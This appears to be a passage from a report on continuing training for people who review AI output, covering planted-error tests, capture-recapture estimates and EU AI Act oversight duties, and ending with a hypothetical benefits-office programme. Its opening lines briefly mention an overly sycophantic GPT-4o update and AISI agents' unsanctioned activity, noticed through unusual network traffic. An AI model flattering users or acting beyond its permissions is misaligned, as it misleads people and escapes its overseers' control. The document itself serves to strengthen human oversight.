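OpenAI took about three days to recognise that its GPT-4o update was too sycophantic, with access to feedback from a very large number of users. AISI's agents began their unsanctioned activity on 25 July, and its security staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July. Both organisations have specialist staff and found these problems quickly. A slight bias, or an omission that leaves no trace in the text, could go unnoticed for much longer.

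The first explanation of a newly discovered failure may also be wrong. Immediately after the accident at Three Mile Island, the regulator told operators never to override the automatic safety features, but it soon modified this instruction. On 5 April 1979 it told plants with similar reactors to keep at least two of the main cooling pumps running when the emergency water came on. On 26 July it told them to switch the pumps off, as the President's Commission recounts. An operator briefed only in May would have learned the opposite of the later rule.

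Correct information can still take months to reach the people who need it. At Three Mile Island, analysts without a nuclear background screened reports of incidents at other plants, and the summaries sometimes took months to circulate. The person responsible for them in the training department often could not read them for several more months. Operators had one two-hour class a year on experience from other plants. An AI developer's list of known limitations could similarly be delayed between the purchasing department that receives it and the reviewers who need it.

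### When reviewers forget

People lose skills they do not use. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. After more than a year without practice, people performed on average about 1.4 standard deviations worse than they had at the end of training. If performance follows a bell curve, someone who was average at the end of training would then perform worse than about 92% of newly trained people. Performance declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones.

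None of those studies concerned AI review, so the figure is only a rough guide. Reviewers also practise most of their job every day, so a caseworker who reads summaries all week will not forget how to compare one with a transcript.

The skill most at risk is recognising rare failures. If a fault affects one summary in a thousand, a caseworker who reviews 20 summaries a week will encounter it about once a year, and will get no practice from it if they miss it.

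A written briefing can slow forgetting if reviewers keep it at hand, but they have to remember to consult it. It works best when something in the output prompts them to look, as a citation might. It works less well for omitted facts, which can't prompt them.

The Berlin simulator experiments cannot show how quickly the benefit of practice fades, because the students took the test on the same day.

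### When the cues disappear

A briefing may stop helping even reviewers who remember it perfectly, because the signs it described have disappeared. A reviewer taught to look for clumsy wording or garbled dates will catch fewer errors once the system writes smoothly and formats dates properly. Passi and Singh point out that agents' failures also become harder to notice as the systems become more seamless.

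The written reasoning that many models produce is a cue of this kind. A briefing might advise reviewers to read it and look for a step that doesn't follow. Passi and Singh warn against relying on it, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. A coherent explanation might reassure the reviewer even when it doesn't match what the agent did. A log of the files the agent opened and the commands it ran is better evidence, though it takes longer to read.

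A cue can also lose its meaning without disappearing. At Three Mile Island, the instructions told operators to close a second valve if the pipe behind the relief valve became hotter than 130°F. By the time of the accident, the temperature had been well above that for weeks, and nobody had closed the valve. According to the President's Commission, a shift supervisor testified that the control room never had fewer than 52 alarm lights on. The operators could see these warnings but could not use them to tell a dangerous day from an ordinary one, because the warnings were always present.

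An AI system that attaches the same caution to every answer creates a similar problem. A caseworker who reads "this summary may contain errors" might open the transcript at first, but probably won't after several hundred summaries with the same warning.

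## Testing reviewers with planted errors

A review log leaves out the errors that reviewers miss, so an organisation needs planted errors to estimate how many there are. Airports have tested their screeners this way for more than 20 years.

### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Airports typically do this to 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. The system records every fictional item as a hit or a miss. In the EU, screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold must take extra training, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their results.

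*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examines how informative these hit rates are. It analyses 1.2 million responses by 728 screeners over four years at one airport, which added fictional items to 2.9% of bags.

Some fictional items are much easier to spot than others, so a screener's score depends partly on which ones they happen to get. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. A reliability of 0.7 is good enough for comparing groups, but experts recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for an individual. On average, it took 125 fictional items per screener to reach 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9.

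Over the four years, the number of items needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first six months to 189 in the last six. The average hit rate had risen, so most screeners' scores were bunched near the top and harder to tell apart. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have remembered the pictures, since the airport replaced only about a tenth of them each year. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

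They also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on fictional items had nearly 50% higher odds of finding a real one. But hit rates were higher for fictional items than for real ones. The scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners or following a trend, but a screener who finds 90% of the fictional items will probably find a smaller share of real threats.

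The airport's data also lacked a false-alarm rate. The system counted rejected bags, but screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized bottles. A higher score could therefore mean that screeners were better at detecting threats or just that they were more suspicious.

### Planting errors in AI output

An organisation that tests reviewers of AI output can fill this gap by including outputs that somebody has already checked and found sound. Suppose it wants to test caseworkers on four types of error in asylum summaries: an omitted arrest, an invented statement, a statement attributed to the wrong person and a wrong date. Testers introduce one error into each of some sound summaries, leave others unaltered, and place them all in the ordinary queue. They then calculate a hit rate for each type of error and a false-alarm rate from the unaltered summaries.

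A flag should count as a hit only if the reviewer points to the planted error. Otherwise, a caseworker who objects only to clumsy wording in a summary from which an arrest was deleted would get credit for finding the omission. If the caseworker approves the altered summary, the software must restore the original before anyone decides the claim.

Flags on ordinary outputs are harder to score because they may mark real errors that nobody planted. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI system that checks research papers. The system caught 60% of 90 planted errors. People separately examined 316 flags it had raised on unaltered papers and judged 83% of them correct. The 83% doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because it is a share of the flags rather than of the error-free material.

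Reviewers can catch most errors and still reject many correct outputs. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), untrained people checked matches made by face-recognition software. At the software's strictest setting, they caught about 80% of the false matches, but their d', a measure of how well they distinguished false matches from correct ones, was only about 1. By the usual formula, this implies that they also rejected more than 40% of the correct matches. Their ability to catch errors also varied between algorithms that were about equally accurate, so a test result from one system may not hold for its replacement.

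Good planted errors are hard to make. Litvak (2026) planted errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* and had to start again because AI models caught the first set too easily. To make the errors harder to catch, Litvak deleted text as well as inserting mistakes. A planted error can also turn out to be debatable. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted 34 errors in their *EduPanel* experiment, which tested experts on faulty AI ratings, and discarded eight as invalid.

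Rare errors are easier to miss, so reviewers will probably do better on a test in which half the outputs are faulty than they do at work. An AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) also looked up more figures when researchers told it that errors were more common. Testers can keep the error rate realistic by adding a few planted errors to the normal queue over several months.

### How many planted errors are enough

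A reviewer who catches ten planted omissions out of ten may still miss one in four. If their true hit rate is 74%, the chance of catching ten in a row is 0.74 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 5%. Ten out of ten therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a hit rate of at least about 74%. For a perfect score on n planted errors, the formula is:

lowest plausible hit rate = 0.05^(1/n)

| Planted errors caught | Lowest plausible hit rate (95% confidence) |
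|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 61% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 29 of 30 | 85% |
| 30 of 30 | 90% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

A reviewer who misses all ten planted errors could still have a true hit rate of up to 26%, so this result does not prove that they cannot detect that type of error.

Measuring the effect of training takes even more planted errors. For each error type, testers need about 93 before the training and another 93 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 50% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level.

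Airports can collect such numbers because screeners look at hundreds of bags a day. A caseworker who reviews 20 summaries a week, 3% of them with a planted error, would take more than three years to see 100 planted errors. A team of 20 such caseworkers would see 12 a week, or 30 of each of four error types in ten weeks. That is enough for a rough picture of what the team misses but far too few to rank its members. A team average can also hide large differences between reviewers. A hit rate of 50% might mean that everyone catches half of the errors, or that half the team catches nearly all of them and the rest hardly any.

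Pooled results can also show how working conditions affect detection. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a four-month field study in which screeners could work for up to an hour instead of the usual 20 minutes. Their hit rate on over 6,000 fictional items fell during a session only when they were checking many bags a minute. An organisation could similarly find out whether caseworkers miss more planted omissions late in the day or when the queue is long.

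### Noticing an error and acting on it

In the *EduPanel* experiment, 12 people with teaching experience rated 12 educational videos on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how much they agreed with each, and could change their own ratings. Dong and colleagues had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They had warned the participants that the AI could be wrong, but had not told them about the planted errors.

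The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and with 10% of the AI's correct ones, which gives a d' of about 1.1. They had already rated each video themselves, so they could compare the AI's score with their own. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They also caught undeserved praise more often than undeserved criticism (51% versus 40%).

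The experts seldom changed their own ratings, revising 21% of them after seeing a planted score and 17% after seeing a correct one. Noticing an error thus had little effect on whether they revised a rating. In this experiment that was often sensible, because an expert who had rated a video correctly had no reason to change the rating after seeing a wrong AI score.

A caseworker who notices an omission in a summary but approves it anyway has failed. A test should therefore record both whether reviewers noticed the planted error and whether they corrected, rejected or reported it. If a team notices eight omissions out of ten but corrects only three, training with more examples of omissions will not help much. The caseworkers may lack time, or may not know whether they are allowed to reject a summary.

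It also helps to record what reviewers looked at. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* caught a third of the planted wrong figures when it could look up one line of a company's accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. It missed only the errors it didn't check. A person with the same record would need more time or better advice on where to look, rather than more practice at recognising errors.

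### Planted errors that look artificial

Planted errors can be recognisable because they look artificial. In airport screening, a bomb projected into an X-ray image may appear to pass through the solid heel of a shoe or lie at an odd angle to the other items in the tray. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) measured how much such clues help screeners by showing 83 of them a selection of 600 real test images, with and without the fictional item.

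Items at an odd angle were easier to find, but items that seemed to pass through other objects were not. About one image in six contained an oddly angled item, and Riz à Porta and colleagues estimated that without these images, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of fictional items instead of 11.7%. The system also often put threats into nearly empty trays or simple bags, a less obvious problem with a much larger effect. The hit rate was about 10 percentage points lower when the researchers left those images out. Testing reviewers with an omission planted in the summary of a five-page transcript may likewise be a poor way to predict how they would cope with 50 pages.

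The wording of a planted error can reveal it. For *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert contradictions into AI research papers, then asked people to rate 50 of the contradictions. The raters found that 34% did not fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences and 8% sounded obviously AI-written. Sounding AI-written would hardly matter in a document that an AI wrote, but a break in the flow could lead a reviewer straight to the planted error.

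Testers can avoid much of this by reusing errors the system has really made. These look natural, although they will lean towards errors that people found easy to notice. Testers can also ask a colleague to guess which outputs contain planted errors, and discard any that the colleague picks out for the wrong reason. Some airports prepare images of complete bags in advance, which lets them remove unrealistic ones and include harmless bags to measure false alarms. This works only if screeners cannot tell that the image doesn't match the bag in front of them. Likewise, a caseworker who interviews claimants in person would recognise a made-up case.

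### How testing changes reviewers

Reviewers who know about planted errors may check more carefully, so they could catch a larger share of errors during testing than they otherwise would. This matters less if the testing is continuous, as it is at airports, where screeners know that the system monitors them but not which bags it will use to test them.

Feedback can also mislead reviewers. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who flags a bag and learns that it contains no fictional threat may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. A caseworker who flags a real omission and reads "this was not a test" could make the same mistake, so the message should add that the flag still needs checking. Airports also need covert tests to remind screeners that a threat can be real.

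If managers reward or penalise reviewers only on their hit rate, reviewers can protect themselves by flagging more outputs, including sound ones. If managers set a target for the number of errors found, reviewers may stop looking when they reach it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) describes this risk in software inspection, where developers read documents or code to find defects.

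### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Capture-recapture is another way to estimate how many errors reviewers miss, and it doesn't require planting any. Biologists use it to estimate the number of animals in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Software engineers adopted the method in 1992, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Two inspectors read the same document independently, and an error that both find counts as recaptured.

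estimated total = errors found by the first × errors found by the second ÷ errors found by both

Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors in a batch of summaries. A second reviewer finds 24, including 18 of the 30 that the first reviewer found, or 60%. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the errors, the total is 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40. Together the two found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so about four remain.

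Now suppose that the batch also contains ten errors of a type neither reviewer can recognise.

| | Without the unrecognisable type | With ten such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the first reviewer | 30 | 30 |
| Found by the second reviewer | 24 | 24 |
| Found by both | 18 | 18 |
| Estimated total | 40 | 40 |
| Actual total | 40 | 50 |
| Missed by both | 4 | 14 |

The extra errors do not change the estimate, because they do not affect what the reviewers report. The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find, but the reviewers cannot recognise these ten. Two reviewers who took the same course are especially likely to miss the same errors.

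Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on real inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. The researchers recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. It can adjust for errors that only one inspector in five notices, but it has no information about errors that nobody notices.

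Estimates can also be too high. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* compared estimates with naturally occurring defects in documents from a university course, and found them too low after one inspection but too high after two. False alarms are one possible cause. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) points to a similar problem in ecology, where mistakes in reading DNA samples create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. If the first reviewer in the example also flags six sound passages as errors, the estimate rises from 40 to 48. Somebody therefore has to verify the reported errors before using the formula.

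### Reviewers with different blind spots

Adding reviewers helps most when they miss different errors. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI reviewing systems. The best caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but together the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times revealed no additional errors. Two people with the same training may be more like one model run twice than two different models, so an organisation might gain more by pairing a subject expert with someone who knows how the AI fails.

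All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about pre-registration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and about whether the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system noted that either was missing. Without the planted errors, the systems' reports could not have revealed this shared weakness.

Litvak considered estimating how common each type of error is by dividing the number reviewers find by the share of planted errors of that type they catch. If reviewers catch 10% of the planted errors of one type, the actual number of errors of that type should be ten times the number they report. This fails for a type that nobody catches, because it would mean dividing by zero.

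Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 planted errors. Some of the comments that didn't match a planted error may still have been correct, since the papers probably had faults of their own. Combining 11 systems would also combine their false alarms. Litvak used an AI judge to decide which comments matched a planted error, and only spot-checked its decisions.

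A different method can sometimes remove a shared blind spot. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight designs of AI judge on pairs of medical notes, one complete and one with a fact missing. The judges gave the incomplete note the lower score only 50–63% of the time, where 50% is chance. They detected omissions much better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. Caseworkers could try the same procedure, though it would take much of the time that the summaries save.

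### Finding error types that nobody has planted

Testers can plant only errors they can think of, so a team that catches every wrong citation, wrong date and omission planted in a test may still miss other types of error. To find these, an organisation has to audit a sample of outputs, including ones that no reviewer flagged, against independent evidence of what is correct. For a summary, that evidence is the full transcript, and for a diagnosis, it might be a later biopsy.

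In *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues had three commercial AI systems write notes on 142 medical consultations, then audited the 565 notes against the transcripts. AI models searched each note eleven times for particular known failures and once for any other failure, and a stricter panel of models then tried to refute each finding. About 31% of the notes contained at least one confirmed failure.

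One kind of failure fitted none of the published classifications, so a tester working from them would not have planted it. In one consultation, a clinician suggested a thumb splint, then immediately rejected it and chose a wrist brace. Two of the systems recorded the thumb splint as treatment given.

The audit also suggests that testers are poor at guessing where a system will fail. Fox and colleagues wrote 30 of the consultations and filled them with details that such systems tend to get wrong. Of the notes on these consultations, 18% contained a confirmed failure, compared with 43% of the notes on recorded British consultations. The recordings differed from the written scenarios in other ways, so those details may have been harder to handle than this comparison implies.

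Auditors need to check outputs that seemed fine. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on food benefits in the United States. Even when the simulated AI flagged every error it could detect, 21 jurisdictions reached the accuracy target if people reviewed only flagged cases, compared with 27 if they also did ordinary reviews of other cases.

Finding rare types of fault requires large samples. A sample of 203 summaries, like the one the Home Office's experts checked after the rollout, has an 87% chance of including at least one with a fault that affects one summary in 100, but only an 18% chance if the fault affects one in 1,000. The experts would have needed about 3,000 summaries for a 95% chance of including the rarer fault. Even then, the audit would have missed it unless they noticed it and thought it worth reporting.

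The measured error rate also depends on how strict the auditors are. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model the same 1,295 suspected errors, it confirmed 9% under strict instructions and 79% under lenient ones. An organisation that changes its auditors' instructions could therefore see its measured error rate multiply even though the system has not changed. Clinicians who checked small samples upheld nearly all the confirmed findings, including 12 out of 12 in one sample. They also judged all 13 of the rejected findings they saw to be real errors, so the strict standard had probably excluded many genuine failures.

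Once an audit has uncovered a new type of error, testers can plant examples of it in the review queue. A clinic that learned about the thumb splint, for instance, could plant 30 withdrawn treatments in its AI-written notes over the following months and count how many its doctors catch before signing.

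## What continuing training needs to contain and when to renew it

Tests with planted errors show an organisation which failures its reviewers miss. Training has to teach reviewers to recognise those failures, and it has to be updated as the system changes. The EU's AI Act requires training for people who oversee high-risk systems, but largely leaves the organisations that use those systems to decide what the training covers and how often it is repeated.

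### What the AI Act requires

The Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, from deployers, which use them in their work. It bans some AI practices and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and Annex I covers products such as medical devices.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, reworded Article 4 and postponed the duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26.

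| Article | Who has the duty | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Support the development of AI literacy among staff | 2 February 2025 (present wording since 27 July 2026) |
| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Supply instructions that include the system's limitations | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | As for Article 13 |
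| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | As for Article 13 |

High-risk systems already in use on those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. None of this binds the Home Office, since Britain is no longer in the EU.

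Article 4 of the EU AI Act used to require organisations to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" as best they could. They now have to support its development, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers argued that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small companies in particular. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes the decision to keep a duty at all.

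The Act's definition of AI literacy covers informed use and awareness of opportunities, risks and possible harm (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A reviewer could meet this definition without having seen their own system fail. In 2025, under the old wording, the European Commission warned that only asking staff to read a system's instructions "might be ineffective and insufficient". According to Inside Privacy, the Commission did not prescribe a syllabus or require certificates, but National Law Review reports that it expected training to cover risks such as hallucination.

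Article 13 gives deployers some information they can use in training. A provider's instructions must state how accurate the system is and which known or foreseeable circumstances could affect that accuracy. A benefits office might learn that accuracy drops on handwritten forms, but the provider does not have to include an example of a faulty output. The instructions must also list the changes the provider had planned when it first assessed the system, but this list would not cover an unplanned update.

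Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant limitations, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26, given in full on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, comes closest to a duty to train reviewers. One could argue that a reviewer who cannot tell invented rules from real ones lacks the "necessary competence", or that a course on a model that has since been replaced no longer counts as the necessary training. But the article does not mention examples of failures or repeated training.

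The amended Act uses the term "failure modes" in Article 25, which deals with companies that turn someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use. The article does not require anyone to pass that information on to reviewers.

Article 27 comes closest to a rule on renewing training. Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies and some companies must assess its impact on fundamental rights and describe how people will oversee it. They must update the assessment when they consider part of it out of date. After a model change, an office could therefore have to revise its description of oversight but have no explicit duty to retrain its reviewers.

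The EDPS's 2025 guidance is more specific about training, although it is not a legal interpretation. It recommends showing reviewers a sample of the system's failures during training, because this can reduce automation bias. It also suggests feeding audit findings into training and giving reviewers periodic "awareness checkpoints", such as a simulated anomaly, but sets no interval for them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise counts "known-wrong cases" as part of competent training.

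The binding rules require understanding, competence and training, while examples are recommended only in non-binding advice. McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody explains how to provide the trained person the law expects.

Results from planted-error tests would be better evidence that the training worked than attendance records, which show only who attended. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties for poor oversight, notes that outsiders can observe whether an organisation assigned and trained someone, but that this is a poor proxy for effective oversight. It cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors that 40 clinicians made when reading knee scans with AI help.

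### A programme and the evidence for it

No experiment has tested a complete programme of continuing training for reviewers of AI output. The parts below have very different support.

| Part of the programme | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Showing reviewers real failures | Experiments in simulators and with AI error patterns, mostly on other tasks |
| Pairing faulty outputs with sound ones | Indirect evidence from luggage images and from people who applied patterns too widely |
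| Practice with immediate feedback | Good results in airport training, though other features may explain part of them |
| General checking routines | Bainbridge's argument and tests on AI judges; otherwise judgement |
| Reporting oddities and sharing confirmed ones | Accident investigations that found warnings had not reached operators; otherwise judgement |
| Retraining after a model change | An experiment showing that updates can make people's expectations wrong, but no test of retraining |
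| A fixed interval between sessions | Evidence that unused skills fade; the length of the interval is judgement |

### The failure register

The programme starts with a register of known failure modes for each version of the system. Each entry contains a real faulty output, a similar output that is correct, when the failure occurs, its frequency and severity, and the check that reveals it.

Suppose an AI system drafts decisions on housing benefit and sometimes miscalculates applicants' income. One applicant earns €620 every two weeks, which is 26 payments a year, so the monthly income is 620 × 26 ÷ 12, or about €1,343. The draft doubles the payment and gives €1,240.

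The matching correct case is an applicant who earns €620 twice a month, on the 1st and the 15th. That makes 24 payments a year, so the monthly figure of €1,240 is right. A reviewer who has seen only the faulty draft might learn to distrust every doubled payment, but seeing both cases teaches them to look at the payment dates.

An office should use an audit of randomly chosen outputs, not the review log, to estimate how often each failure occurs. Severity is partly a value judgement, because the office has to decide how many small overpayments are as bad as one wrongful refusal.

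Knowing which drafts a failure affects can save reviewers a lot of time. For example, if a failure affects 10 of 1,000 drafts and a two-minute check raises the share reviewers catch from 20% to 70%, they catch five more errors. Checking every draft takes about 33 hours, or nearly seven hours for each extra error caught. If the failure occurs only in the 100 drafts for applicants who are paid every two weeks, checking just those takes 3.3 hours, or 40 minutes for each extra error.

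The same calculation helps decide what to teach. Coverage and error ratio show whether a pattern catches many errors without flagging too many sound outputs, but they don't measure how long the check takes or how much harm it prevents. Seven hours of checking may be reasonable if it prevents an eviction, but excessive if it only corrects a misspelt street name.

### Practice on mixed cases

Reviewers then practise on a mix of faulty and sound outputs. A half-hour session might contain ten short extracts, each with the documents needed to check it. The reviewer decides whether each extract is sound and points to any error. The trainer or a computer program then shows the right answer and the check that confirms it.

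Correct extracts need an explanation too. A reviewer who wrongly flags the applicant with two payments a month should learn why €1,240 was correct. The number of faulty extracts should vary, or reviewers will look for a fourth error because there were four last time.

Each session should use new examples. If the same faulty draft is used every month, reviewers may remember the applicant's name instead of learning to check payment dates. It also seems sensible to include an occasional error that is not in the register, so that reviewers don't treat the register as a complete list. I know of no experiment on how often to do this.

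Practice material that contains frequent errors can leave reviewers too ready to flag outputs, so trainers should tell them the real error rate before they return to the queue.

The session should also cover what to do after finding an error. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Poland's employment offices used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Practice in spotting wrong classifications would have achieved little in those offices.

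### Routines for errors that nobody has catalogued

A register cannot cover undiscovered failures. Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI agents are designed to work flexibly, so nobody can list all their possible actions and failures in advance. Reviewers therefore also need routines that do not depend on knowing the failure beforehand.

One check is to recompute any figure the decision depends on, using the original documents. Adding up the numbers in the draft would confirm that two payments of €620 make €1,240, but would not reveal that the applicant receives 26 payments a year.

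Reviewers can also open the source of each statement the decision relies on. If the draft decision is to refuse a claim because the applicant's savings exceed the limit, the reviewer opens the bank statement and the rule that sets the limit. This can expose an invented rule, a misread balance or an account that belongs to somebody else, even if the reviewer has never seen the system make these mistakes.

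To catch omissions, reviewers can list what the draft should contain before they read it. They might go through the application form and note who lives in the household, what each person earns and whether anyone has a disability.

Reviewers can also check whether the case suits the system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the AI Act's requirements into questions for organisations, including whether overseers have guidance on recognising unsuitable input data or conditions. In a benefits office, unsuitable input could be an unreadable scan or a form from another country.

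These routines still miss some errors, such as a slight bias across thousands of cases or a false statement in the source itself. They also work only if people have enough energy and knowledge to carry them out. Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching overseers to recognise signs of fatigue, rotating them and preserving their skills in the underlying work. For example, a reviewer could occasionally decide a case without a draft.

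### Reporting oddities

Reviewers need an easy way to report something that looks strange, even if they can't prove it is wrong. A short form could ask for the passage, what seemed odd and what the reviewer checked. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a related three-month study in which tutors read students' conversations with an AI afterwards and gave structured feedback on its answers.

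Pooling reports matters because one person may see too few cases to notice a pattern. Suppose a failure affects one draft in 500, and ten reviewers each check 30 drafts a week. Each reviewer encounters the failure about once every 17 weeks, but the team as a whole does about once every 12 days. If reviewers report half of these cases, a coordinator can expect two reports in about seven weeks.

Somebody then has to investigate the report. If it reveals a new failure, the coordinator adds the failure to the register and sends the example and its check to every reviewer. If the draft is correct, the coordinator explains why to the person who reported it. The draft may also make a useful contrasting case, since someone has already mistaken it for a failure.

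Gaube and colleagues distinguish layers of oversight, each of which can use the information. The reviewer corrects the individual draft in real time. At the systemic level, developers may retrain or redesign the system, and compliance officers can enforce legal or contractual duties. Article 26 of the AI Act also requires deployers to inform the provider where relevant, and to suspend use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may pose certain serious risks.

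Organisations also have to pass information back to their reviewers. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* raises the question of which anomalies an organisation must report to its overseers, and how. If an office sent every report to its supplier but told its own staff nothing, the other nine reviewers would be as unprepared as before.

### When to renew training

A briefing can become less useful because the system changes, new failures are discovered or reviewers forget what they learned. An organisation can decide in advance which events will trigger new training.

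| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A new model or prompt | Recheck the register, audit new outputs and teach what has changed |
| A new kind of case | Audit a sample of these cases and add examples |
| An incident or a confirmed new failure | Show everyone the example and the check |
| A falling hit rate for one error type | Find out whether reviewers are failing to look, recognise or act |
| A set interval | Practise rare failures and the general routines |

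A prompt here means the standing instructions an organisation gives a model. Changing one sentence in the prompt can change the drafts even if the model stays the same, so the office's own staff may need to tell the training coordinator when they edit it.

After a model change, testers can rerun the cases that produced known failures on the new version. If none of 60 such cases fails, the new model's failure rate on cases like these is probably below 5%, with 95% confidence. Because a language model can write a different draft each time, testers should also rerun the old model to see how often its failures recur.

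Old cases cannot reveal the model's new failures, so testers also have to audit new outputs. A random sample of 300 outputs has a 95% chance of including at least one with a failure that affects 1% of outputs.

Retraining needs a threshold, because hit rates fluctuate by chance. If a team's true hit rate for an error type is 85%, it will miss nine or more out of 30 planted errors only about 3% of the time. A threshold of nine misses would therefore seldom lead to needless retraining. If the true hit rate fell to 65%, this threshold would detect the drop about 78% of the time.

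The right interval between training sessions is uncertain. Airport screeners in one successful program practised for about 20 minutes a week, but their task was visual and they trained on a large library of threats. A monthly session is a reasonable starting point for reviewers of text, and test results can show whether it is enough.

### A year in a benefits office

In a hypothetical office, ten reviewers check AI-drafted housing-benefit decisions. Each checks 30 drafts a week for 46 weeks a year, spending 20 minutes on each draft. Together they check 13,800 drafts a year, which takes 4,600 hours. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

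According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, so having a reviewer does not exempt such an office from the AI Act's stricter rules.

The office begins the year with three failure modes from an audit of its pilot. A fourth appears after a model change in July.

| Failure mode | Possible harm | Similar draft that is correct | Check |
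|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles pay that arrives every two weeks | Overpayment that the office later reclaims | Doubles pay that arrives twice a month | Count the payment dates |
| Cites a paragraph that does not exist | Refusal without a legal basis | Cites a real but rarely used paragraph | Open the regulations |
| Leaves out a household member | Benefit too low | Leaves out someone who moved away before the claim | List the household from the form first |
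| Treats a one-off payment as regular income (from July) | Benefit too low or refused | Counts a quarterly payment that appears once in the bank statement | Look for the payment in earlier statements |

In January, each reviewer spends four hours on the register, mixed practice and the general routines. Half-hour practice sessions follow in every month except July. From March to May, the office plants 30 errors of each type and includes 90 drafts that someone has checked and found sound.

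The supplier announces a new model for July. Testers rerun 60 cases in which the old model had cited an invented paragraph, and the new one cites real paragraphs every time. They also audit 300 fresh drafts and find no invented paragraphs, but three drafts count a tax refund or a gift as monthly income. The office archives the invented paragraphs, adds the new failure to the register and holds a 90-minute training session before the switch.

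A second round of tests runs from September to November.

| Failure mode | Share of drafts affected | Caught in spring | Caught in autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay doubled | 2% | 26 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Invented paragraph | 1% until July | 28 of 30 | Not tested |
| Household member left out | 1% | 25 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| One-off payment as regular income | 1% from July | Not tested | 21 of 30 |
| Sound drafts wrongly flagged | – | 6 of 90 | 8 of 90 |

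The hit rate for omitted household members falls by more than the threshold. The coordinator finds from the reviewers' notes that half the reviewers have stopped listing the household first. The new model opens each draft with a tidy paragraph about the household, which makes the list seem unnecessary. A one-hour refresher in November uses drafts in which that paragraph is incomplete.

| Work over the year | Hours |
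|---|---|
| January course (10 reviewers × 4 hours) | 40 |
| Monthly practice (10 reviewers × 10 sessions × 30 minutes) | 50 |
| July session (10 reviewers × 90 minutes) | 15 |
| November refresher (10 reviewers × 1 hour) | 10 |
| Preparing the register and practice material | 60 |
| Preparing drafts for two test rounds (360 × 20 minutes) | 120 |
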